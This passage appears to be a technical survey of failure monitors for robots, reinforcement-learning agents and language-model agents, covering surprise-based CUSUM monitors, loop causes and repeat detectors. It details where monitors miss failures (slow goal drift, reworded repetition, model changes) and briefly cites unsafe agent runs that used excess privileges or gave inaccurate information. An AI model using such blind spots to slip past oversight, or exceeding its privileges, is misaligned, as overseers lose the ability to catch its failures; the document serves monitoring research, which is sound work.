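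Nav2's *AMCL*, a documentation page for open-source robot navigation software, suggests rates of 0.1 for the fast average and 0.001 for the slow one. Suppose both averages stand at 1 when the fit drops to 0.2 and stays there. The probability of a random guess is about 8% after one update, 32% after five and 52% after ten. However, Nav2 sets both rates to zero by default, so neither average moves and the recovery mechanism is off until a user changes them.

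This monitor compares how well the robot's recent sensor readings fit the map with how well earlier ones did, instead of using a fixed threshold. It therefore works both in buildings where the readings always fit well and in buildings where they never do. But readings can also fit badly because people are standing in the way. Gamallo and colleagues designed their system for a museum tour-guide robot that is surrounded by visitors all day, so they gave it a fish-eye camera pointing at the ceiling and a map of the ceiling lights, which visitors seldom block. A brief false alarm would do little harm anyway, because random guesses in the wrong places get low weights and soon disappear.

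### Surprise in a learned world model

The robot's designers gave it a map and a model of its sensors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) can instead learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) use such a model to detect novelties, which they define as sudden and permanent changes in how the world looks or works. In one of their examples, the cars abruptly become invisible in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a road.

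They rejected the Q-learner monitors' method of watching for a fall in reward, because an agent may receive rewards only rarely, and by the time they fall it may be too late to recover. They also wanted to avoid a threshold that somebody has to tune, because tuning requires some idea of how large the change will be, and a novelty is by definition unanticipated.

Their main experiments use DreamerV2, a world model that keeps a summary of the agent's history and describes the current situation in a compressed form. It forms this description twice, once from the history alone, as a prediction, and once from the history and the new image together. The difference between the two is the surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They treat an observation as normal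 as long as

D(both ‖ history) ≤ D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image)

The words in brackets show whether a description is based on the history, the image, both or neither. The left side is the surprise. The right side is the limit, which measures how much the image alone helps when the program has erased the history. In a familiar world, the surprise is small because the history predicts the image well, and the limit is large because the network recognises the image. For example, if the three divergences are 1, 10 and 4, in that order, the surprise of 1 is well below the limit of 10 − 4 = 6. If a novelty changes them to 8, 9 and 7, the surprise of 8 exceeds the new limit of 9 − 7 = 2, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the image is misleading, the limit can become negative, and any observation then triggers an alarm because a divergence is never below zero.

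Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this rule in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot control, with 300 runs in each altered environment. They compared it with RIQN, an earlier detector that predicts each feature of the observation with an ensemble of networks and applies CUSUM to the errors. In unaltered environments, RIQN raised false alarms at an average rate of 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the control tasks, even though the team had tuned its settings for each environment. The new rule's rate was 1% or less in every environment, without tuning.

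The new rule also usually detected changes sooner. It flagged the invisible cars at once, while RIQN took about three steps. When one arm of the player's character in the game Boxing stopped working, the new rule needed 53 steps on average and RIQN 348. RIQN was faster in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, where it detected a small disturbance after 6 steps and the new rule after 52. This was partly because RIQN raised alarms so often in that task, where its false-alarm rate reached 68%. For some subtle changes, the new rule's scores were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.51 when a simulated four-legged robot's joints became slightly looser or stiffer.

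Surprise can also come from gaps in the agent's training. In one grid world, the agent always started on the left and walked through a door to a goal on the right, so it almost never saw the back of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal as the novelty to be detected, but the detector reacted mostly to the agent looking back through the open door. Its accuracy was 49%, rising to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides. The alarm was defensible because the view of the door was new to the agent, but an operator would have looked for a change in the world and found none.

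### The noisy television

In the door example, the prediction error comes from too little experience, so more training removes it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists three other causes. The outcome may be random, the predictor may lack information or be too simple for the task, or training may have failed to find a good predictor even though the model could represent one. An agent can't tell from the raw prediction error which of the four causes produced it.

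Researchers know this difficulty best from work on curiosity, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. The reward is meant to make the agent explore what it doesn't yet understand. But if the agent finds a television showing static, it can never learn to predict the next image, so the reward never runs out and the agent stays in front of the screen. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The problem appeared in the maze, although it had not appeared in the study's experiments on games. The study also notes that an orderly process can be just as unpredictable as a random one if the agent has a poor predictor or a limited view of the world.

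*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a small world in which the unavoidable prediction error can be calculated. In the left half of a 30-by-30 grid, each square always shows the same pattern. In the right half, every visit produces a new pattern of 200 pixels, each on or off with equal probability. The best possible prediction for such a pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels, this gives a distance between prediction and observation of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, which training cannot reduce.

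Unlike the curious agent, a monitor might treat prediction error as a sign of trouble. It would then raise alarms for as long as the agent stayed in the noisy right half. Dividing the error by its normal spread helps if the spread is calculated from data that include the noise, because an error of 7 is then routine. But a single spread for the whole grid would be too small for the right half and too large for the left, where an error of 7 would be a sure sign that something had changed. The monitor needs a separate estimate of the normal error for each kind of situation.

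The problem and its first remedy both date from 1991. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error, then for reducing that error over time. An agent watching static can't reduce its error, so the second reward gives it no reason to keep watching. *Curiosity-Critic* builds on the same idea. A monitor could use the reduction in error to tell noise from novelty, but only if its predictor keeps learning during the run and the agent has time to wait for it to learn.

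Another remedy is to ignore everything the agent cannot affect. This keeps a television that changes by itself from distracting the agent, but not one with a remote control, because the agent's own action then causes the unpredictable change. Other methods estimate how much of the error is irreducible, or try to separate noise from novelty after the event, as *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) does. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed neural network with random weights, given the current observation, instead of predicting the future. The observation completely determines that output, so the error depends much more on how familiar the observation is than on how random the world is.

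### Errors about one's own actions

An agent can also get an unexpected result because its action differed from the one it intended. More practice will help a tennis player who keeps serving faults because of poor technique, but not one whose faults are caused by a strong wind. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) describes an experiment on whether neural networks can learn this distinction.

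The task was a game called "observe or bet". On each turn, the agent could either watch which option paid out, without earning anything, or bet on an option, without seeing the result. Within each block of turns, the game had a fixed probability of randomly changing the agent's bet. Observing was worthwhile when this probability was low, because the agent could use what it learned, but pointless at 100%, because the agent's choice had no influence on the bet.

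The researchers trained networks with a short-term memory on many versions of the game, so that a good network could work out during a block how much control it had. Networks trained only to earn rewards failed to adjust their behaviour to the level of control. The researchers then added a single unit, trained it to predict how often the agent's choices would take effect, and fed its output into the part of the network that chooses actions. These networks adjusted their behaviour and performed much like people, both in this game and in a second one where the agent could also "sleep" to increase its control.

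In the successful networks, the level of control accounted for the main patterns of activity in the memory layer, which was not the case in the reward-only networks. A gap between the intended and the executed action is an action prediction error, and in these experiments the agents adapted only when their training included predicting it. Reward alone was apparently too indirect, because a lost bet could mean either that the agent had chosen badly or that its choice had been changed. Since the successful networks received an additional training signal about the quantity they needed, the experiment supports training such a prediction explicitly, but does not show whether a larger or longer-trained network could have learned it from rewards.

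### A surprise monitor for language-model agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies prediction, normalisation and CUSUM to language-model agents. Its monitor works from telemetry, the measurements that any program running the agent can record at each step. The monitor has no access to the model's hidden states and does not call a second model.

In the basic version, each step becomes a list of 43 numbers in three channels. The first 32 represent the step's text, and a simple formula computes them from the text's three-character sequences. Another four describe how uncertain the model was about the tokens it produced. The other seven record the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

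For each channel, the next step's numbers are predicted by an echo-state network, a neural network whose fixed, random internal connections turn the steps so far into a kind of memory. Dubey fits only the final layer, by ordinary regression, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. The fitting uses only healthy runs, so the monitor needs no examples of failure.

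The monitor compares each prediction with the observed step, divides each residual by its spread in other healthy runs, squares it and keeps the largest result in each channel. It averages this figure over several networks and, after the usual normalisation, adds it to the channel's own CUSUM. The run's score at each step is the highest of the three sums. If the monitor averaged all 43 numbers, a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers would barely change the average. Dubey found that separating the channels contributed more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network did better than the echo-state network in the same arrangement.

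The threshold comes from a false-alarm budget, the share of healthy runs that the user is willing to interrupt. The monitor scores a set of healthy runs that it wasn't fitted on and records the highest score in each. With a budget of 5% and 100 such runs, the threshold is set so that only five of them exceed it. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest score, it accounts for the many chances of a false alarm within a run. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and the fullest version of the telemetry adds about 0.7 milliseconds.

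Dubey tested the monitor and several alternatives on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents ran on three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, lightweight commercial model. More capable agents may fail in other ways, so the detection rates may not apply to them. Dubey is inconsistent about how realistic the runs were. He reports 770 runs with live agents and real tools in the introduction, describes all the runs that way in a later section, and mentions mock tools in the list of limitations.

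### What the monitor detected

Most of the failures were deliberate. Dubey injected a fault at a known step, which makes it possible to measure whether and when the monitor reacted. The detection rates varied widely across nine datasets, not all of which contained every type of failure:

| Injected failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Cascading tool errors | 0.17 to 1.00 |
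| Abrupt drift from the goal | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of five datasets |
| Garbled data from a tool | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The rates for loops are high even though a loop is easy to predict once it has begun, presumably because this predictor doesn't learn during the run. It has learned from healthy runs how one step usually leads to another, and in those runs an agent seldom takes the same step again and again. Each repetition therefore differs from what it predicts, and CUSUM adds up these errors.

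Corrupted content is harder to detect because the agent may read the wrong document, summarise it and move on with the usual timing and no errors. Dubey therefore added a channel of nine measurements of the tool results, including how well a result matches the query and whether its data format is valid. This raised detection of corrupted content from 0.28 to 0.59 overall, and detection of the other failures rose slightly. The channel made no difference where the corruption left the text of the results unchanged. A wrong number in the right format also remains undetectable without an outside source to check it against.

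The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had different weaknesses from the monitor. It read the steps of a sample of runs, detected 55% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It found all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of what Dubey calls context corruption, all of which the monitor caught in the same dataset. Using both would therefore catch more failures than using either alone.

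CUSUM also needs time to detect a fault. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with one that uses much less computation, has no memory and measures only how far a step lies from the typical healthy step. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run continued for no more than three steps after the fault, and 40 points higher when it continued for nine or more. In datasets of short runs, the memoryless monitor sometimes did better overall.

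This dependence on time weakened the results on outside data. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor ranked these runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold that limited false alarms to 5%, it detected only 4.8% of the failures. An alarm triggered at random in 5% of runs would catch about as many. The monitor did better on ATBench, a set of safe and unsafe runs, where it detected 31% of the unsafe ones. It caught about half of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

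### Moving the monitor to another model

The monitor's baseline for a normal run comes entirely from the healthy runs it was fitted on. Dubey fitted and calibrated one on agents using Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. Its AUROC was 0.527, little better than guessing, and it raised an alarm on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it reached 0.885. The failures in the Llama runs were therefore detectable, but the monitor's original baseline came from a different model.

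The monitor also did no better than chance after a move from the 7-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. That result is harder to interpret, because even a monitor calibrated on the smaller model reached only 0.556. Changes other than a new model can have the same effect. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must match the agent's actual working conditions, including its tools, typical delays and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). Fitting takes only seconds, but each time the agent changes, somebody has to collect healthy runs and confirm that they are healthy. For an agent whose model is updated often, this could be most of the work of using the method.

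Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed without any interference. In seven of them the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented figures, and in one it mixed up retrieved information. With its existing calibration, the monitor caught only one of the three runs with invented figures. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score failures lower than successes. Even a monitor calibrated at the same temperature raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no reason to expect the rates measured with injected faults to hold in ordinary use.

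Simple checks did better on many of these failures. A five-line test of whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven silent stops, with no false alarms. Dubey then wrote checks that recompute a total from the tool results the agent received and confirm that the agent made every required call. On one set of runs, these caught 96% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the same checks caught 93% of the failures, again with no false alarms. They also worked on Llama 3.1 without adjustment, because the correct sum doesn't depend on which model computes it. Dubey later used them to trigger repairs. But such checks can be written only when someone can state in advance what a correct result must satisfy, as with a sum or a list of required calls.

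### Why slow drift escapes

In Dubey's tests, the monitors that relied on surprise at each step caught most abrupt changes of goal between them, but all of them missed slow drift from the goal. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon might find some flights, look at hotels near the airport, then at restaurants near the hotels, and end up collecting recipes for salt cod. Each step follows naturally from the one before, so a monitor that predicts the next step from recent ones makes only small errors.

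CUSUM is designed to detect small, lasting errors, but the errors from gradual drift can be too small even for CUSUM. If the topic moves by 0.2 normal spreads at each step, the prediction error is about 0.2, no larger than in a healthy run. The surprise stays below the allowance k, so S stays near zero. After 30 steps the topic has moved six spreads from where it started, and there is still no alarm. A smaller k would make CUSUM more sensitive, but ordinary variation would then accumulate in S and cause false alarms. The two averages in the robot's localisation system have a similar limit, because w_slow follows any decline that is gradual enough.

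A monitor can detect this drift by comparing the current step with a fixed reference, such as the user's request, instead of with the previous step. Among Dubey's measurements, only one that checks the whole trajectory for internal consistency reacted to slow drift, and only weakly. Distance from the request is also an imperfect guide, because useful work can lead far from the original wording. For example, an agent fixing a failing test may work for an hour on a configuration file that the user never mentioned.

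## Why agents repeat themselves and how loops are detected

A program can look for loops by comparing an agent's current step with earlier ones, which seems easier than detecting slow drift. The comparison is harder when the agent repeats itself in new words, and some repetition is useful. The causes of loops help to explain which detectors work and when.

### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and sometimes it repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in open models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The rates below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always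 outputs the most probable token.

| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters: 76% | Distilled Qwen, 32 billion: 37% |
| Student and teacher | OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion: 30% | QwQ, 32 billion: 4% |
| Problem difficulty (OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion) | 20 hardest problems: 51% | 20 easiest problems: 13% |

OpenThinker3's developers trained it on text written by QwQ, a method called distillation. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as QwQ, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. The other comparisons fit this explanation, because small models learn less accurately and solutions to hard problems are harder to learn. However, one model, Phi-4-reasoning, did not loop more on hard problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but Pipis and colleagues suspect that even a very large model will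 loop if the problem is hard enough.

### Choosing the easy action

Errors in learning can cause loops in two ways. In one, the model can't identify which action would make progress, so it keeps choosing an easy action that makes none. Suppose the training data contain n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. The teacher takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes an easy action available in every situation, such as restating a known fact. A model that can't distinguish the situations has to use the same action probabilities in all of them. It fits the data best by matching each action's overall frequency, which is p for the easy action and (1 − p)/n for each correct action.

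With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7. The student assigns probability 0.3 to the easy action and 0.7/5 = 0.14 to each of the five others. The five total 0.7, but greedy decoding compares single actions, so it picks the easy one. If that action leads back to the same situation, the student makes the same choice again. At p = 0.3, greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever n is 3 or more. With n = 2, each harder action would have probability 0.35, which is higher than the easy action's 0.3.

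Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on walks through simple mazes, each with a start, a junction and five paths, one of which led to the goal. At each step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. The network didn't learn which path to take at the junction. With greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes. Picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the loops disappeared.

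OpenThinker3 did something similar on a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating how to sort a pair and never got any further. QwQ made substantial progress when given the same text up to the start of the loop.

### Repeating the same mistake

On another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3 repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. A preference for easy actions does not explain this loop, because the model moved forward on each attempt.

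Pipis and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a second maze experiment, where the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but it tended to favour the same path each time. Its top choice was unchanged in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, this slight preference made the network take the same path repeatedly. On average it entered its most-visited path almost 12 times per maze, and it reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

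The network's errors persist over time. Even its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, so the persistence cannot come only from favouring paths the network had already taken. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited paths removed all the loops.

Pipis and colleagues observed that the longer a real model repeats itself, the more likely it is to continue. They reproduced this in the maze by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. These examples were too rare to affect the network's early choices, but after it had looped for a while, its probability of going back to the start rose towards 1. A detector that reacts early is therefore more likely to catch the agent while it can still change course.

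### What higher temperature changes

At temperature T, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between options, and a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding. For the student with one easy action at 0.3 and five others at 0.14, this gives:

| Temperature | Chance of the easy action | Chance of choosing it ten times in a row |
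|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |

Long loops become very unlikely at temperature 1, but the student still chooses the correct action with a probability of only 0.14, compared with the teacher's 0.7, so after leaving a loop it usually takes a wrong path. In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner needed 25. The network reached the goal in 72% of mazes, and the teacher did in nearly all. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Raising it works much better when the learning errors are small. In the maze where the network was off by only 0.05, a higher temperature increased its success rate from 44% to about 99%, with walks as short as the teacher's.

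Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Adjusting the temperature during the run reduced the share of runs with loops from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, so most of the looping remained. Randomness in what the agent observes may have a similar effect. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports fewer action loops when the agent's observations were noisy, and more success where loops were rarer (a correlation of −0.69 between loop rate and success rate).

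### Loops in agents built on recent models

An agent can repeat actions as well as text. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments and the same result. They tested agents on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tool-use exercises. They ran each agent both with its full history and with a program that summarised older steps when the history grew too long.

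| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

These rates are high partly because a single repeated call is enough to count. The summaries also began early, at 4,096 tokens for Qwen and 1,400 for Gemini, while agents in ordinary use keep much longer histories. The figures are better evidence of the effect of losing history than of how often loops occur in practice.

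To test this effect directly, Chen and colleagues copied Qwen3-8B's history at 300 points where it was about to act and deleted the record of the most recent call from half the copies. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Even with its full history, though, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs, and summaries that listed past actions gave loop rates of 52% to 63%, about the same as ordinary summaries. With the full history, repeats rose from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20, though only longer runs, which may be on harder tasks, get that far.

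Stronger models repeat themselves too. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks in *Same Context, Different Agents*. Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, repeated an identical action in 28% to 29% of runs. Replacing the agent's history with a short working memory increased repetition in every group of models, including the group with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On one question, GPT-5.5 normally answered in five to seven calls. With the short memory, it had recorded the same answer by the ninth call but kept verifying it for about 300 more actions.

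Runs with loops fail more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests with summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. This doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures, because a hard task can cause both loops and failure. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, used two language models to label 105 failed runs of a simple phone agent, and a person settled the disagreements. Repetitive loops were the main problem in 20 of the 105 runs.

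### Rules that count repeats

The simplest protection is a step limit, though it is crude. Khan and Khan note that LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default.

A more specific rule compares both calls and their results. Chen and colleagues' detector ignores differences in spacing and argument order, then checks whether the same call has already returned an identical result at any earlier step. The coding agent OpenHands uses a component called StuckDetector, which Khan and Khan describe as a set of fixed rules for five patterns of stagnation. One rule flags the agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts repetition from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state.

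Exact comparison can miss loops because many programs print the time or the duration of a run. An agent that repeats a failing test might get "3 failed in 0.41s" and then "3 failed in 0.43s". These results differ, so the detector misses the loop unless a developer removes such details first.

A rule that looks only for identical steps in a row misses an agent that alternates between two actions, A-B-A-B. Other rules look for longer cycles. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, counts a sequence of states that ends where it began as a loop only if the agent then repeats the sequence. A single return to an earlier state may just be an agent backing out of a dead end. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark, counts immediate repeats of the same state and action if they make no progress on the task.

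### A detector for a phone agent, step by step

Favreau and colleagues combine several of these rules in mobile-use, an Android agent made by the company Minitap. Their detector reduces each screen to a fingerprint, a short code computed from the app in use and the properties of every element on the screen. It masks clock times, so a screen doesn't look new each minute. The following is a simplified version of the rules:

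```
after each step:
    before = fingerprint of the screen before the action
    after  = fingerprint of the screen after the action
    add (before, action, after) to the history

    if fewer than 3 steps have passed since the last warning:
        continue without checking

    if (before, action) occurs at least 3 times in the last 12 steps
    or the last 3 actions (except waiting and note-taking)
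        left the screen unchanged
    or the last 8 steps involve at most 2 different screens:
        give a warning
```

Suppose the agent is looking for the Bluetooth switch and wrongly expects to find it under Display:

| Step | Screen before | Action | Screen after | Times this pair has occurred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Open Settings | Settings | 1 | |
| 2 | Settings | Tap Display | Display | 1 | |
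| 3 | Display | Go back | Settings | 1 | |
| 4 | Settings | Tap Display | Display | 2 | |
| 5 | Display | Go back | Settings | 2 | |
| 6 | Settings | Tap Display | Display | 3 | Warning |
| 7 | Display | Go back | Settings | 3 | Pause |
| 8 | Settings | Tap Display | Display | 4 | Pause |
| 9 | Display | Go back | Settings | 4 | Pause |
| 10 | Settings | Tap Display | Display | 5 | Second warning |

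The pause gives the agent time to respond to the first warning. If a second warning comes before a new screen appears, the program marks the current part of the task as failed and makes a new plan. On the same run, Chen and colleagues' rule would have raised a flag at step 4, while a rule that requires four identical steps in a row would never have raised one.

The detector gave 43 warnings in 22 of the 232 test runs. On a subset of 90 tasks, the agent succeeded in 79.4% of runs with the detector and 80.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. Even if the warnings had saved half of the 22 runs, overall success would have risen by less than five percentage points, too little for a test of this size to detect reliably. The agent is also prompted to review its history and change strategy after repeated failures, so some loops may have ended before the detector could react.

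### When a repeated state proves an endless loop

If a program's current state fully determines its next one, a single repeated state proves that the program will never stop. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might choose each move based only on its position and heading, in a room where nothing else changes. If it returns to the same position with the same heading, it will repeat everything it did after the first visit, including the return. If there are N possible combinations of position and heading, the robot must either stop or repeat one within N moves.

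This proof needs a finite number of states, each of which fully determines the next. A language-model agent usually meets neither condition. Its next action depends on the model's context as well as the screen, and the context grows with every step. When a test fails for the second time, the screen may be the same as before, but the context now shows that the last edit didn't work. With random sampling, even an identical context can lead to a different action. The outside world can also change by itself, for example when a slow job finishes. A repeated screen therefore never proves that the agent is in a loop, though each repeat is stronger evidence of one.

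Some settings make an agent more likely to get stuck in a loop. Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness from its output, and deleting old history stops its context from growing. With both settings, an agent that sees only its last few steps can return to exactly the same context, and if its surroundings haven't changed either, it will repeat itself until something outside stops it. Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B agent used greedy decoding and looped most often, in 65.3% of runs, when the program cut off the old history. But many of those loops may have occurred because the agent had no record of its past actions, rather than because its context repeated exactly.

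### Falling entropy before a loop

Rules that count repeats can react only after the repetition has begun. Duan and colleagues looked for an earlier sign in the entropy of the agent's actions, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to do next. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. Duan and colleagues estimated the entropy from the probabilities of the tokens that make up each action.

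They found that entropy gradually falls below its normal level tens or even hundreds of steps before a loop starts. To detect the fall, their monitor uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the most recent steps with steps from runs without loops. The test pairs each recent step with each normal step and counts how often the recent one has lower entropy. If there were no real difference, the recent step would have lower entropy in about half the pairs. A much larger share means that the agent's actions have become unusually predictable.

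The method gives more warning than a counter, but it needs token probabilities, which some commercial model providers don't supply. Entropy can also be low when an agent is working well. For example, an agent that can reliably rename 50 files will assign a high probability to each action, so the comparison is fair only if the normal runs include that kind of work. Dubey's surprise monitor also depends on representative healthy runs.

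### Polling and rewording

An agent that repeatedly checks on a slow job, like the one that asked ten times about a compilation, is behaving correctly, but it is in a loop by Chen and colleagues' definition from the second query on. The exact-match rule raises no alarm if each reply includes a higher completion percentage, because the result is then new. The phone agent's detector reduces false alarms by leaving waiting actions out of its unchanged-screen rule. A developer could also give the agent a tool that waits and returns only when the job is done, replacing the ten calls with one.

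The model itself can distinguish some useful repeats from loops. Chen and colleagues compared points where repeating a call would be a loop with points where another try was reasonable because the same call had earlier returned something different. With its history available, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 17% of samples where that would be a loop and 52% where it was reasonable.

Rewording can hide repetition from a detector that compares words. An agent may write "The config file is missing, so I should look for it", and a few steps later "Since I can't find the settings, my next move is to search for them". The Jaccard index, a simple measure of similarity, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. These two sentences share 4 of 21 words, which gives 0.19. The commands "read file a.py" and "read file b.py" share 2 of 4 words and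 score 0.5, although reading two files in turn may be sensible. Any threshold low enough to flag the reworded sentences would therefore also flag these commands.

Comparing meanings works better on the two sentences. A neural network can turn each text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, or a language model can read the recent steps and judge them. Khan and Khan instruct their prompted monitor to report a loop when the agent returns to earlier arguments without substantive progress, whatever words it uses. But similar steps are also common in good runs. Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs with full history and compared the odds of failure with and without each kind:

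| Kind of repetition | Share of runs | Odds of failure, relative to runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Arguments alternate A-B-A | 3.3% | 3.10 |
| Nearly the same call | 75.7% | 0.68 |

Nearly identical calls appeared in three-quarters of runs, and those runs failed less often than the others. A detector that treated such calls as loops would mostly interrupt normal searching. Alternating arguments are the strongest warning sign, but they are too rare to help a detector catch many failures. Calls that return something new are more strongly associated with failure than exact repeats are, possibly because agents make more of them on long, difficult tasks.

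The next table applies each type of detector to four simple cases. The entries follow from how the detectors work and are not measured results.

| Detector | Failing test, rerun unchanged | A-B-A-B | Polling a slow job | Same idea in new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Stops it late | Stops it late | May stop it | Stops it late |
| Same call and result, four in a row | Detects | Misses | False alarm | Misses |
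| Same call and result at any earlier step | Detects | Detects | False alarm | Misses |
| Repeated state and action, waiting ignored | Detects | Detects | No alarm | Misses |
| Falling entropy | Probably detects | Probably detects | Possible false alarm | May miss |
| Similar meaning | Detects | Detects if it compares enough steps | False alarm | Detects |

No detector handles all four cases, and the agents in *Stop Going in Circles* repeated themselves in successful runs too. The paper therefore treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure.

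### Finding unbounded loops before the agent runs

These detectors all monitor an agent as it runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a program, IAL-Scan, that instead searches the agent's code for "infinite agentic loops", in which the agent can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit.

One example is a program that requests a plan from a language model and tries to read the answer. If the answer is in the wrong format, the program ignores the error and sends the same request again. It has no limit on retries, time or cost, so this continues for as long as the model gets the format wrong. In another example, an assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, so the conversation gets longer with every attempt.

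IAL-Scan translates the agent's code into a graph of model calls, tool calls, decisions and stored data, including connections that a framework creates automatically. It searches the graph for cycles that the agent can reach and that involve costly calls or growing data. For each cycle, it checks whether a firm limit applies to the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count either if the outer loop can restart it indefinitely. Finally, the language model GPT-5.5 filters out candidate cycles that look harmless.

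Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects written in Python. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which the filter reduced to 74. Two researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had limits in places where IAL-Scan didn't recognise them. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the confirmed cases, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no limit on turns for 14.

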